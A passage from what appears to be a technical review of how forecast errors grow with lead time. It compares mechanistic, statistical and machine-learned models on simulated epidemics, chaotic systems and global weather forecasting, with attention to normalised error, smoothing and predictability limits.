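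The mechanistic model had lower errors than the network overall. In the slower epidemic, its MAE over all origins and steps was 0.189 times that of the persistence baseline, compared with 0.227 for the network. In the faster epidemic, the figures were 0.094 and 0.127. Part of this advantage may come from the starting conditions. The simulated epidemics began with 1,000 infected people spread across the age groups in proportion to their size, and the mechanistic model used the same pattern with an unknown total. The network was trained on epidemics that began with one infectious person in each age group, so it could adjust to the different start only by shifting its curve earlier or later.

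The lead does not come from a better estimate of the reproduction number. When the team fitted both models to the complete series, the network's estimates were off by 0.1% and 1.1%, and the mechanistic model's by 1.0% and 2.0%.

Increasing the noise to a standard deviation of about 14% narrowed the gap: the mechanistic model's MAE was 8% lower than the network's in the slower epidemic and 11% lower in the faster one, compared with 17% and 26% with less noise. On London's real deaths, which the shared equations describe much less well, the network had the lower overall error.

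### Why the normalised error fell with the horizon

In the slower epidemic, both models seem to improve as they forecast further ahead. The network's normalised MAE fell from 0.477 at week 1 to 0.142 at week 4, and the mechanistic model's fell from 0.382 to 0.118.

These figures are ratios of the model's error to the persistence baseline's error at the same step, so they fall whenever the baseline's error grows faster than the model's. Persistence repeats the last count, which is a poor forecast for a growing epidemic. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and these stage lengths, infections at first multiply by about 1.66 each week, so the persistence error is ten times as large after four weeks as after one. A model whose error tripled over the same period would have a normalised error 70% lower at week 4 than at week 1.

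Rama and colleagues themselves warn that the falling scores do not necessarily mean more accurate forecasts. They publish only the ratios, but their overall scores make it possible to estimate how the raw errors changed. The overall normalised MAE is a ratio of means, so it weights each week's ratio by the baseline's error in that week. Baseline errors in the proportions 1, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.1 reproduce the network's overall score,

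$$\frac{1(0.477) + 1.7(0.272) + 2.5(0.203) + 3.1(0.142)}{1 + 1.7 + 2.5 + 3.1} = 0.227$$

and also the mechanistic model's score of 0.189. Other proportions fit as well, but if the baseline's error rises from week to week, it has to be roughly three times as large at week 4 as at week 1. Multiplying the ratios by these proportions gives the approximate raw errors, in units of the baseline's error at week 1:

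| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised MAE, network | 0.477 | 0.272 | 0.203 | 0.142 |
| Normalised MAE, mechanistic model | 0.382 | 0.257 | 0.155 | 0.118 |
| Estimated baseline error | 1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Estimated raw error, network | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Estimated raw error, mechanistic model | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The raw errors hardly changed with the horizon, although the normalised scores make forecasts for week 4 look three times as accurate as those for week 1. An error curve this flat is unusual, but the set-up can explain it. Both models had the right equations, so little error built up from step to step, and the noise in the count they forecast affected every step. In their forecasts for the peak week, the largest miss was about 18%, and misses also did not grow systematically with the step.

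In the faster epidemic, normalised error fell while raw error grew. The network's normalised RMSE fell from 0.340 at week 1 to 0.154 at week 4, and the mechanistic model's fell from 0.228 to 0.122. The same calculation with squared errors suggests that the baseline's RMSE again roughly tripled. If so, raw RMSE rose by about a third for the network and by about 60% for the mechanistic model. Readers can tell how a model's error grows from a normalised error curve only if the baseline's own error curve is shown with it.

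### Outbreaks from a different simulator

One way to reduce the bias is to generate the data with a simulator that none of the competing models uses. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) did this with Covasim, which simulated the contacts and illnesses of individual people in a population of one million. The researchers produced 324 outbreaks by varying four properties of the disease and using four patterns of mobility, including lockdowns and seasonal changes. Every 20 days, fourteen models forecast how many people would be in hospital 7 and 14 days later.

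Seven of the models were mechanistic and divided the population into groups, as in the London model, but not by age. Four were autoregressive, predicting each day from a weighted sum of previous days. These count as simple learned models because their weights come from the data. The other three were two exponential curves and a baseline that repeated the average of the last seven days. The study did not include neural networks.

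The table gives the MAPE for some of the models:

| Model | Kind | 7 days | 14 days | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR-Mob | mechanistic, with mobility data | 21% | 41% | 2.0 |
| SIRH3 | mechanistic | 24% | 47% | 2.0 |
| SIRH4 | mechanistic | 33% | 54% | 1.6 |
| SIRH-Multi2 | mechanistic, with mobility data | 135% | 418% | 3.1 |
| VAR | autoregressive, with mobility and case data | 31% | 110% | 3.5 |
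| ARIMA | autoregressive | 32% | 135% | 4.2 |
| Linear regression | autoregressive | 76% | 545% | 7.2 |
| Exponential curve | statistical | 17% | 39% | 2.3 |
| Seven-day average | baseline | 55% | 100% | 1.8 |

From day 7 to day 14, the errors of the autoregressive models grew by factors of 3.5 to 7.2, while those of six of the seven mechanistic models grew by factors of 1.5 to 2.1. In the study's results, the error of SIRH-Multi1 more than doubled, from 37% to 78%, although the text lists SIRH-Multi2 as the only mechanistic model whose error at least doubled.

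The difference probably arises because an autoregressive rule can extend a recent rise for two weeks, while a mechanistic model slows the rise as fewer people remain susceptible. The MAPE's heavier penalty for over-forecasts also makes the difference look larger. Two horizons are too few to show the shape of an error curve.

Béchade and colleagues also dropped the worst 5% of each model's forecasts before calculating the MAPE, because some fits had failed. As a result, the models were not all scored on the same cases, and the table omits their most extreme failures.

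When the models were ranked on each forecast, VAR had the best average rank by RMSE at 7 days and tied for first at 14 days, even though its 14-day MAPE was worse than the baseline's. It was often among the closest models but sometimes missed by a very large amount, and ranks don't measure the size of a miss. As the horizon lengthened, all seven mechanistic models improved in average rank and all four autoregressive models fell. The mechanistic models' percentage errors still grew, so a better rank, like a lower normalised error, doesn't necessarily mean that the forecasts improved.

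Each of the 14 models was the best on some forecasts and the worst on others, depending largely on the phase of the outbreak. On probabilistic forecasts 14 days ahead, VAR did very well when each case infected more than 1.2 others, but six models did better when transmission was low. SEIR-Mob was the best model when transmission had almost stopped, but seven models beat it when transmission was high. An average over all phases therefore depends on how many forecasts come from each. Béchade and colleagues left out times with fewer than ten people in hospital, which made up 44% of the data, because otherwise the best model would have been one that does well when there is hardly any disease.

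The experiment also shows that correct parameter values help little when a model's structure differs from that of the system. SIRH1 used the simulator's true average recovery times, 8 days for ordinary cases and 18 for severe ones, while SIRH4 had to estimate both. SIRH1 had a slightly lower MAPE at 14 days, 50% compared with 54%, but SIRH4 had the better average rank by RMSE.

Simulated data can still be too easy to forecast. The models received daily figures without delays or reporting errors. When the team delayed the mobility and case data, VAR's forecasts worsened more than SEIR-Mob's. By MAPE at 14 days, eight of the 13 other models beat the seven-day average on the simulated outbreaks, but only one did on real COVID-19 admissions from five countries.

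### Learned equations and neural networks

A hybrid model can also learn its equations from data. In *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning*, Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi (2026) start from a list of candidate terms, such as the number of susceptible people multiplied by the number of infectious people. They use regression to select the terms that explain the rate of change, dropping those with very small coefficients. They then re-estimate the most important coefficients over successive short periods, so that these can vary over time, and train a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict them from the weather. To make a forecast, they run the equations forward with the predicted coefficients.

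They compared this hybrid with a version whose coefficients stay fixed and with two purely learned models. One was a CNN-LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and the other used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Two datasets came from simulations, of an epidemic and of a population that feeds on a resource. The other two were real: greenhouse gases near oil sands ponds in Alberta, and counts of cyanobacteria, which can be toxic, in the province's lakes. The table shows the MAE for one variable from each dataset:

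| | Varying coefficients | Fixed coefficients | CNN-LSTM | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic, infected people | 9.9% | 14.0% | over 21% | about 21% |
| Simulated populations, resource | 5.4% | 5.1% | 18.8% | 15.9% |
| Methane | 12.0% | 24.5% | over 25% | over 16% |
| Cyanobacteria | 3.0% | 3.3% | 2.2% | 10.8% |

The team rescaled every series to run from 0 to 1, so an error of 10% here is a tenth of the series' range, not a MAPE of 10%.

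Letting the coefficients vary reduced the error by about four percentage points in the simulated epidemic, where the true transmission rate changed with the seasons. It did not reduce the error in the simulated populations, where the true coefficients were constant.

The comparison with the purely learned models is much weaker evidence because those models had less information. Chakraborty and colleagues gave them only outside variables such as the weather, and no past values of the series they had to forecast, whereas the equations started from the latest state of the system. For the two simulated datasets, they generated the weather separately from the epidemic and the populations, so it contained no information about either, and any model that relied on it would have done badly. They also smoothed every series over 30 points, which makes the latest value a good guide to the next few. They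 did not include a persistence baseline, which would have shown how much of the hybrid's accuracy came from having the latest value.

On the cyanobacteria data, where the outside variables were real measurements, the CNN-LSTM had the lowest error. That test covered only five monthly observations, so the difference between 2.2% and 3.0% is weak evidence about which model is better.

The hybrid's settings mattered at least as much as the choice between fixed and varying coefficients. The team chose the length of the fitting periods and the number of varying coefficients using data from before each test period. The settings that proved best in hindsight would have reduced the error for infected people from 9.9% to 2.5%.

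All these errors are averages over whole test periods, which lasted 30 days except for the cyanobacteria. They suggest which model was more accurate over the whole period, but the study does not report errors by step, so we can't tell which model's error grew faster.

### Chaotic systems

Experiments on chaotic systems more often report the whole error curve. In *Dynamical errors in machine learning forecasts*, Fang and Mengaldo (2025) trained four types of neural network to predict a chaotic system's next state from its last three, then fed the predictions back in to forecast further ahead. They tested the networks on several systems, including forecasts from 5,000 starting states of the Lorenz model, a very simplified three-equation description of convection. They measured time in Lyapunov times, each the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

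For three of the networks, the error rose but stayed bounded out to ten Lyapunov times. The fourth, a graph neural network, had a similar error after one step but broke down completely after about one Lyapunov time. A developer choosing by one-step error could easily have picked it. In the error bound, this means that networks with a similar $\varepsilon$ can have a very different $L$. Gross's linear model, which had a tiny training error but failed almost immediately, is a more extreme case of the same problem.

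In two larger chaotic systems, a wave equation and a turbulent flow, most networks' errors also rose and then levelled off. Once that happens, the error curve no longer distinguishes realistic forecasts from unrealistic ones. Fang and Mengaldo therefore also measured how complex the system's behaviour is around each state and how long it stays near that state. From two Lyapunov times on, one network's forecasts of the Lorenz model missed part of the true system's range of behaviour, although their error was still bounded. One-step errors also tended to be larger when the true state was complex and changing quickly, so the choice of forecast origins can affect the error curve.

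The study compares only learned models. A mechanistic model with the same equations and starting state as the simulation would have reproduced the data exactly, the most extreme form of the bias in favour of a model whose equations generated the data.

In *The surprising simplicity of forecasting quantum chaotic many-body dynamics*, Perciavalle, Gallo and colleagues (2026) found very different error curves for two learned models. They simulated a chain of ten qubits (quantum systems with two basic states) from 500 starting states and recorded 55 measurable quantities at each step. The models received 500 steps and forecast the next 300. The error of DLinear, a simple linear model, rose at first, then fluctuated around a constant, low level. The error of a Transformer, a much more flexible neural network, oscillated, with larger peaks towards the end of the forecast.

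DLinear made direct forecasts of all 300 steps at once, while the Transformer made iterated forecasts after training on correct previous values. Because the models differed in forecasting strategy as well as flexibility, the result does not show that linear models accumulate less error in general. Testing a direct Transformer or an iterated linear model would help separate the effects of strategy and flexibility.

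A linear model also suits this system, even though it is called "chaotic". Quantum states follow a linear equation, and two nearby states of an isolated system do not drift apart exponentially as they do in the Lorenz model. Each measured quantity is a sum of oscillations with fixed frequencies, so a linear rule can predict its next value from enough past values.

The Transformer's error also varied widely between starting states, which its growing average does not show. For about half of the range, its error was comparable to DLinear's. It was much larger near the states from which the chain regularly returns to its starting pattern, the less chaotic part of the range. Perciavalle and colleagues found that, for several measured quantities, the Transformer's median error was close to DLinear's, but a minority of very poor forecasts raised its mean.

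## Weather forecasts

The largest comparison between learned and mechanistic models is in weather forecasting. Weather centres start global forecasts at least twice a day, and both kinds can start from the same analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that combines observations with a short physics-based forecast. Forecasters can then score both against the same later analyses and observations at every lead time.

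WeatherBench 2, from Rasp and colleagues, provides shared data and scoring code for forecasts of 1 to 15 days and lists each model's starting state. Most of its learned models start from ERA5, but it also includes versions of Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast that start from ECMWF's operational analysis, and physics-based IFS forecasts that start from ERA5. ECMWF keeps similar records for its own models. Its *Scorecard* for two versions of AIFS covers two forecasts a day from January to March 2026 at ten lead times, so the error table for each variable and region has 180 rows and 10 columns.

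Other comparisons control the starting states less well. In *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model*, Daub, Dunstan and colleagues (2025) compare FastNet, a learned model, with the Met Office's physics-based Global Model. They score each model against the dataset it starts from, which is ERA5 for FastNet and the Met Office's operational analysis for the Global Model. ERA5 uses some observations that arrive too late for a real forecast, which may give FastNet a slightly more accurate starting state.

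### Error at each lead time

In 2023, the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet matched or beat the IFS up to ten days ahead. ECMWF began issuing operational forecasts from its own learned model, AIFS, in 2025. *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the IFS in the medium range, out to 15 days, for most surface and upper-air variables. For precipitation, AIFS gains up to a day of lead time over the IFS.

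The number of days gained from a given percentage reduction in error depends on the slope of the error curve. The table shows the effect of lowering Bach and colleagues' example curve for the 500-hectopascal height by 10% at every lead time. The last row shows how much earlier the original curve had the same error.

| | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 7 | Day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original RMSE (metres) | 28 | 49 | 71 | 89 |
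| RMSE 10% lower (metres) | 25 | 44 | 64 | 80 |
| Lead time gained (days) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

A 10% reduction in error adds about a third of a day of lead time at day 3 and almost two days at day 10, because the error curve is nearly flat by then. A large gain in days at long lead times can therefore come from a modest reduction in error.

The advantage of learned models also varies with lead time. FastNet had a lower RMSE than the Global Model for nearly all variables from 12 hours to 7 days ahead, but the Global Model forecast the 500-hectopascal height better for the first four days. FastNet's advantage was generally largest around 48 hours, close to the longest run in its training. Daub and colleagues think this is because the training rewarded accuracy up to that point.

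A learned model can also start out more accurate than a mechanistic one and later become less accurate. *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (Kimpara, Bagheri and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast satellite images of clouds every ten minutes over about a fifth of the Earth. Its mean absolute error was lower than a coarse physics-based model's for about six hours, and higher from then until the test ended at 12 hours. The physics-based model had a large but constant bias, while the network's bias started small and grew.

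Kimpara and colleagues had expected their network to do at least as well as the physics-based model at the later steps, because it also received hourly weather fields from ERA5. They conclude that either the network did not fully use those fields or the fields contained too little information about clouds.

A global average also hides large regional differences. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) maps the errors in ECMWF's five-day forecasts of temperature near the ground. The errors are largest in continental interiors at high latitudes, and they are larger in North America than in Europe.

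### The double penalty

Some of the learned models' lower RMSE comes from smoother forecasts. Suppose a storm will raise the wind by 10 metres per second in one of two towns, each equally likely. A forecast that picks one town has a squared error of zero if it is right. If it is wrong, the squared error is 100 in the town where it placed the storm and another 100 in the town the storm hit, which meteorologists call the double penalty. The expected total is 100, the same as for a forecast of no storm. A forecast of a rise of 5 metres per second in both towns has a squared error of 25 + 25 = 50, although the wind will not rise by that amount in either town.

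According to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, training on squared error makes the fields forecast by AIFS, a learned weather model, too smooth. They have too little energy in features smaller than 1,000 kilometres, and the shortfall grows slightly with lead time.

The smoothing formula given earlier puts a limit on the benefit. If two forecasts have the same correlation $\rho$ with the actual weather, and one has realistic variation while the other has the variation that minimises squared error, the ratio of their RMSEs is

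$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

| Correlation with the actual weather | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE reduction from ideal smoothing | 3% | 5% | 11% | 16% |

Forecasters often consider a forecast useful until the correlation between predicted and actual departures from the normal weather for the date falls to 0.6. At that point, ideal smoothing alone could reduce forecast error by 11%, which is within the range of improvement that ECMWF reports for AIFS. In the first few days, while the correlation is still above 0.9, smoothing could reduce the error by less than 3%.

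Actual models may smooth much less than this ideal. An ECMWF comparison found that GraphCast's ten-day forecasts have only about 7% less variation than the IFS analysis. By the formula, at a correlation of 0.5, reducing variation by 7% lowers RMSE by only 3%, while ideal smoothing lowers it by 13%. Smoothing also differs between variables, and GraphCast smooths humidity more than pressure heights.

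Learned models don't always smooth forecasts at the right scales or lead times. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, compared Pangu-Weather with the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. Pangu-Weather had lost much of its small-scale variation after 12 to 24 hours, while the ensemble average still had most of it. But five days ahead, Pangu-Weather had more variation than the average in larger weather systems. Bonavita attributes at least part of Pangu-Weather's score advantage over the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, to Pangu-Weather's lack of realism.

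Training over longer runs can increase the smoothing. Daub and colleagues lengthened FastNet's training runs one six-hour step at a time, as AIFS's developers did with their model. The error in temperature about 1.5 kilometres up fell at long lead times but rose slightly at six hours. Lengthening the runs beyond about seven steps made the forecasts blurrier but no more accurate.

### Removing the smoothing from GraphCast

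Subich and colleagues tested the effect of smoothing by changing the error measure used to train GraphCast. At any one spatial scale, let $a_f$ be the amplitude of the variation in the forecast, $a_o$ the amplitude in the actual weather, and $c$ the correlation between them. The squared error is then

$$(a_f - a_o)^2 + 2a_f a_o(1-c)$$

The first term measures the error in the amplitude, and the second measures features in the wrong place. A model can reduce the second term simply by making $a_f$ smaller. Subich and colleagues replaced the product $a_f a_o$ with the larger of the two squared amplitudes:

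$$(a_f - a_o)^2 + 2\max(a_f^2, a_o^2)(1-c)$$

When the forecast varies less than the actual weather, shrinking $a_f$ increases the first term and no longer changes the second. The best amplitude is now that of the actual weather, whatever the correlation.

They trained an existing version of GraphCast further with this measure, first on single steps and then on runs of up to 12 steps, or three days. In five-day forecasts, the original model lost a quarter of the energy in features about 1,250 kilometres across. The retrained model kept realistic variation in features as small as about 160 kilometres across.

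To check whether the added detail was useful, they grouped nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and were valid for the same time. They scored each group with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole spread of forecasts with the outcome. A lower score is better. The table shows the results for the 500-hectopascal height, in square metres per second squared:

| Version of GraphCast | 2.5 days | 5 days | 7.5 days |
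|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 | 84.3 | 162.5 |
| Further training on squared error, 12 steps | 31.3 | 82.1 | 155.7 |
| New measure, 1 step | 33.7 | 94.7 | 186.2 |
| New measure, 12 steps | 30.6 | 80.5 | 153.3 |

At 7.5 days, the fully retrained model scored 5.7% better than the original, but further training with the old measure had already improved the score by 4.2%, so the new measure accounts for only a small part of the gain.

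The RMSE of the nine-forecast average hardly changed. This suggests that the sharper model had about as much information about large-scale weather as the original GraphCast, since averaging removes the unpredictable detail from both. But Subich and colleagues did not compare the sharper model with the IFS, so the experiment does not measure how much of a learned model's lead over the IFS comes from smoothing.

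The experiment shows that training over longer runs can add real skill. On the new measure, which doesn't reward smoothing, the version trained on 12 steps scored 18% better at 7.5 days than the version trained on one step. The 12-step version also placed weather features more accurately at every scale.

AIFS's recent history also suggests that smoothing explains only part of the lead. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that version 2 produces more varied forecasts than version 1.1, with slightly worse RMSE and correlation. In the lower stratosphere, however, version 2 gained three days of skill over version 1, which less smoothing would not produce. The gain came after ECMWF added variables from higher in the atmosphere and made other small changes.

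Smoothing matters more for storms than for average scores. Slides by ECMWF's Magnusson compare two-day forecasts of Storm Éowyn, in January 2025, from AIFS and the IFS. AIFS located the strongest wind more accurately but forecast it too weak, at 33 metres per second compared with 46 in the IFS. The two forecasts had similar minimum pressures. Large-scale winds steer a storm, so a smooth model can forecast its track well and still underestimate its strength. In the GraphCast experiment, both models placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 kilometres of its actual position five days ahead, but only the retrained one forecast a realistic strength.

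### How tiny differences grow

An error curve compares a forecast with the actual weather, while another test compares two forecasts that the same model makes from almost identical starting states. In physics-based models, the clouds in the two runs no longer match after 6 to 12 hours, while differences in large weather systems double only about once a day. Errors spread from small scales to large ones, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect, and reach even the largest weather systems after about two weeks.

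In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) tested five learned models and the hybrid NeuralGCM against ICON, a German physics-based model. They took five starting states that represent the usual uncertainty in ECMWF's analysis and shrank the differences between them to 0.1% of their normal size. All runs started on 26 June 2021, when there were many thunderstorms over North America.

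In the most detailed version of ICON, which has a 2.5-kilometre grid, the energy of the wind differences at a height of about nine kilometres grew roughly 100,000-fold in 12 hours. This energy is proportional to the square of the differences, so the differences grew about 300-fold. Coarser versions showed the same pattern with slower growth.

To look for a limit of predictability, Selz and Craig repeated the test with ten sizes of starting difference, from 100% down to 0.1% of normal, and ran each forecast for 45 days. They counted a forecast as useful until the energy of the differences reached a quarter of its ceiling. The table separates runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) from runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which most learned models use:

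| Model | Fast early growth | Limit as starting differences shrink |
|---|---|---|
| ICON, 20 to 80 km grids | yes, around rain and thunderstorms | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather and Aurora | no | none |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on CPUs | no | none |
| GraphCast on GPUs | yes, from numerical noise | about 15 days |
| GraphCast on CPUs, NeuralGCM on GPUs | yes, from numerical noise | about 17 days |
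| FourCastNet and GenCast on GPUs | weak, from numerical noise | uncertain |

For the models with no limit, each further reduction in the starting differences extended the forecast by as much as the one before. NeuralGCM and FourCastNet switched between the groups with and without a limit when they were run on different processors, which a real atmospheric process could not explain. GPUs use less precise arithmetic for these models, and the rounding errors can be larger than the tiny starting differences. The noise was spread fairly evenly over the globe instead of being concentrated around rain, and at small scales it stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level it should have reached.

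These tests covered one starting date, and ICON is only a model of the atmosphere. The 2.5-kilometre version needed too much computing power for the 45-day runs, so the estimate of 12 to 13 days comes from coarser versions. The estimate also depends on the chosen cut-off.

### Why a model can have low error and the wrong growth

RMSE and a test for the butterfly effect can disagree. At long lead times, a forecast of the long-run average has an RMSE 29% lower than that of a realistic forecast with no skill left, but small changes in its starting conditions never make it diverge.

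Learned models fall between these extremes because they are trained on analyses, which differ from the true atmosphere by the full usual uncertainty, a thousand times the differences in the main experiment. Each analysis is therefore consistent with many true states, and a model trained on squared error learns to forecast the average of their outcomes. Two analyses that differ by only 0.1% of the usual uncertainty are consistent with almost the same set of states, so the average outcome is almost the same. Selz and Craig conclude that a perfectly trained model of this kind should give similar forecasts for both.

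This argument also covers the hybrid NeuralGCM, because its learned part corrects the physics-based core to match ERA5, which has the same uncertainty.

The learned models' lack of a butterfly effect probably matters little for today's forecasts. From about 48 hours on, differences grew at a similar rate in every model, including ICON. ICON's growth sped up only when the starting differences were less than about 10% of today's starting errors. Today's larger errors grow directly in the large weather systems, and the learned models can reproduce that growth. If weather centres reduced their starting errors to less than a tenth of today's, a learned model without the early growth would be overconfident. Selz and Craig leave open whether the effect already matters in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or tropical cyclones moving towards the poles.

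### Starting states that reach past 30 days

Estimates that weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead go back to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. More recent physics-based studies give somewhat different limits. For the mid-latitudes, they estimate about 15 days if starting errors fell to a tenth of today's. Experiments with nearly identical starting conditions give 17 days for the mid-latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

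Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge this limit by searching for better starting states. They ran a coarse version of GraphCast from ERA5, compared the forecast with what happened next, and calculated how each number in the starting state contributed to the error. They then adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process. They began with a two-day forecast and lengthened it by three days at a time.

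They did this for 732 starts, two for each day of 2020, using the 14 days of weather after each start. Ten days ahead, the average squared error across all variables was 86% lower than from the original ERA5 states, equivalent to an RMSE about 63% lower. The reduction in squared error ranged from 77% to 91% across starts.

For 61 of the starts, they used the following 32 days of weather and more precise arithmetic. The optimised forecasts' error after 15 days was then about the same as the original forecasts' error after five. The correlation for the 500-hectopascal height stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5 and remained statistically distinguishable from that of the original forecasts until day 33. For most variables, the optimised forecasts varied about as much as the actual weather, so smoothing does not explain the result.

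The method uses the later weather to find the starting state, which breaks the rule that no data from after the origin may enter a forecast, so the results are not forecasts in the ordinary sense. They show that a starting state exists from which GraphCast follows the actual weather for a month, but they do not provide a way to find it in advance.

Vonich and Hakim also gave the starting states to Pangu-Weather, to see whether they were better in general or only suited GraphCast. Pangu-Weather's average improvement in squared error peaked at 21% on day 4, when GraphCast's was 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. An earlier case study of the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest had found similar improvements in both models, but the larger sample did not confirm this. Part of the difference comes from the test itself. GraphCast uses two starting states six hours apart, while Pangu-Weather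 accepts only one and has no input for vertical wind. Converting the states to Pangu-Weather's finer grid also adds error.

Vonich and Hakim think that large-scale weather may be predictable for more than 30 days. If tiny errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no starting state should lead to a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere after that. On this view, the fast growth of small-scale errors has only a weak effect on large weather systems, so leaving it out does little harm to learned models' forecasts. The adjustments to the starting states were about as large as typical errors in an analysis. On average, they strengthened the circulation of air between the equator and the subtropics, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5. The starting states also contain only 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather the forecasts had to match, which makes it harder to explain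 the result as simple curve fitting.

The results also fit the view that the method mainly corrects GraphCast's own errors. A model with errors at every step can still follow the real weather if errors in its starting state offset them. Such a starting state would help another model much less, as happened with Pangu-Weather. GraphCast also lacks the physical growth of small-scale errors that is supposed to cause the two-week limit, so it is a poor test of whether that limit exists.

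The smaller improvement in Pangu-Weather suggests that the starting states contain both kinds of correction, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. Testing these states in a physics-based model that simulates thunderstorms realistically would give stronger evidence about the atmosphere itself.

Even if the atmosphere is this predictable in principle, forecasters may never be able to use that predictability. Vonich and Hakim found that nearby states in GraphCast also drift apart, and the difference between them doubles about once a day. At that rate, a difference grows about a thousandfold in ten days and would grow a billionfold in thirty if nothing stopped it. A month-long forecast would therefore need an extremely exact starting state, which no one could identify from observations alone. Adding the same average adjustment to every ERA5 starting state, instead of adjusting each one separately,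 reduced the squared error by only 1 to 2% over 30 days.

### Large and small time steps

GraphCast and FastNet, like AIFS, forecast in six-hour steps. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, and combines them to reach each lead time in as few steps as possible. A 31-hour forecast takes three steps (24, 6 and 1 hours), and a ten-day forecast takes 10, compared with 40 for the other models. Bonavita found that this approach limits the further loss of small-scale energy after the first day, but notes that switching between networks can make the forecast weather jump unrealistically from one time to the next.

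Kieu (2024), in *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, tested the extreme cases with a simple neural network on a very coarse grid. The paper compared iterated forecasts in hourly steps, which take 240 steps to reach ten days, with direct forecasts that use a separate network for each lead time. The direct version had lower error for the 500-hectopascal height at every lead time beyond 12 hours. After seven to ten days, its mean absolute error was about 120 metres, compared with 200 metres for the hourly version.

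Both errors were above the 100 metres that Kieu gives for the normal variability of this height, so neither version was useful by then. Part of the difference between them comes from smoothing, because each direct network could learn to forecast the average outcome at its own lead time. But if errors follow a bell curve, ideal smoothing can reduce a mean absolute error of 200 metres to 141 metres at best, so the hourly version must have drifted beyond the range of realistic weather.

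The hourly version was also much more sensitive to which variables it received. When Kieu gave the networks only the height instead of five variables, the hourly version's error reached 200 metres in less than two days, while the direct version's error hardly changed.

How fast errors grow depends on the error per step as well as the number of steps. ICON, a physics-based model, needs steps of 4.5 seconds on its finest grid, or 192,000 steps for a ten-day forecast. Physics-based models can take that many because each step changes the atmosphere very little and the equations limit the possible errors. A learned model has a much larger error per step, so reducing the number of steps helps it more.

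How a learned model handles small-scale noise also matters for its stability in long runs. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight learned models for a year. Some broke down completely, some lost the seasonal cycle and some built up too much energy at small scales. The unstable models amplified small-scale variation, while the stable ones removed noise that the researchers added to their inputs. So the damping that makes a forecast too smooth can also keep the model from breaking down.

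### Blending the two kinds of model

Forecasters don't have to choose a single model, because a weighted average can be more accurate than either of two forecasts. Suppose that two unbiased forecasts have RMSEs $s_1$ and $s_2$, and that their errors have a correlation $r$. If the weights add up to 1, the weight on the first forecast that minimises squared error is

$$w_1 = \frac{s_2^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2r s_1 s_2}$$

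If two forecasts have RMSEs of 1 and 1.1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the weighted average with the lowest RMSE gives the better forecast 66% of the weight and has an RMSE of 0.96. The worse forecast helps because some of its errors cancel those of the better one. It would stop helping only if the correlation reached $1/1.1$, or 0.91. Learned and physics-based models make partly different errors. Their RMSEs and the correlation between their errors change with lead time, so the best weights change too.

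Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, tested such blends at 569 Australian weather stations from April to July 2024. They combined AIFS with two physics-based ECMWF forecasts, a single high-resolution run (HRES) and an ensemble (ENS). Before blending the forecasts, they corrected each one's bias separately for every location and lead time, using its errors over the previous 30 days.

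The best weights varied erratically from hour to hour, partly because of noise and partly because the models' biases changed between day and night. Trotta and colleagues therefore made the weights follow straight lines between daily points, from the start of the forecast to ten days ahead. They fitted the weights on one half of the data and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves.

For temperature and humidity (measured as the dew point), AIFS generally had the largest weight early in the forecast, even though all three forecasts had similar errors at first after correction. It also contributed significantly to the wind forecasts. For temperature and dew point, its advantage over HRES grew with lead time. At longer lead times, however, weight can also go to the ensemble, whose average is smooth like the AIFS forecast.

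Overall, the blend of all three had a significantly lower squared error than the blend of the two physics-based forecasts. Adding AIFS helped even where it was less accurate than one of the others. The three-way blend also gave better probability forecasts, measured by the CRPS. A weather centre can use this method without deciding which kind of model is better, but it needs enough recent forecasts to estimate the weights at each lead time.

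## Epidemic forecasts on real data

Even when the equations of an epidemic model stay the same, as those for moving air do, their parameters change when people stay at home, a government closes schools or a new variant spreads. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes noisy and delayed data as one obstacle to epidemic forecasting and social and political dynamics as a more fundamental one, and concludes that these dynamics limit predictability to rather short horizons.

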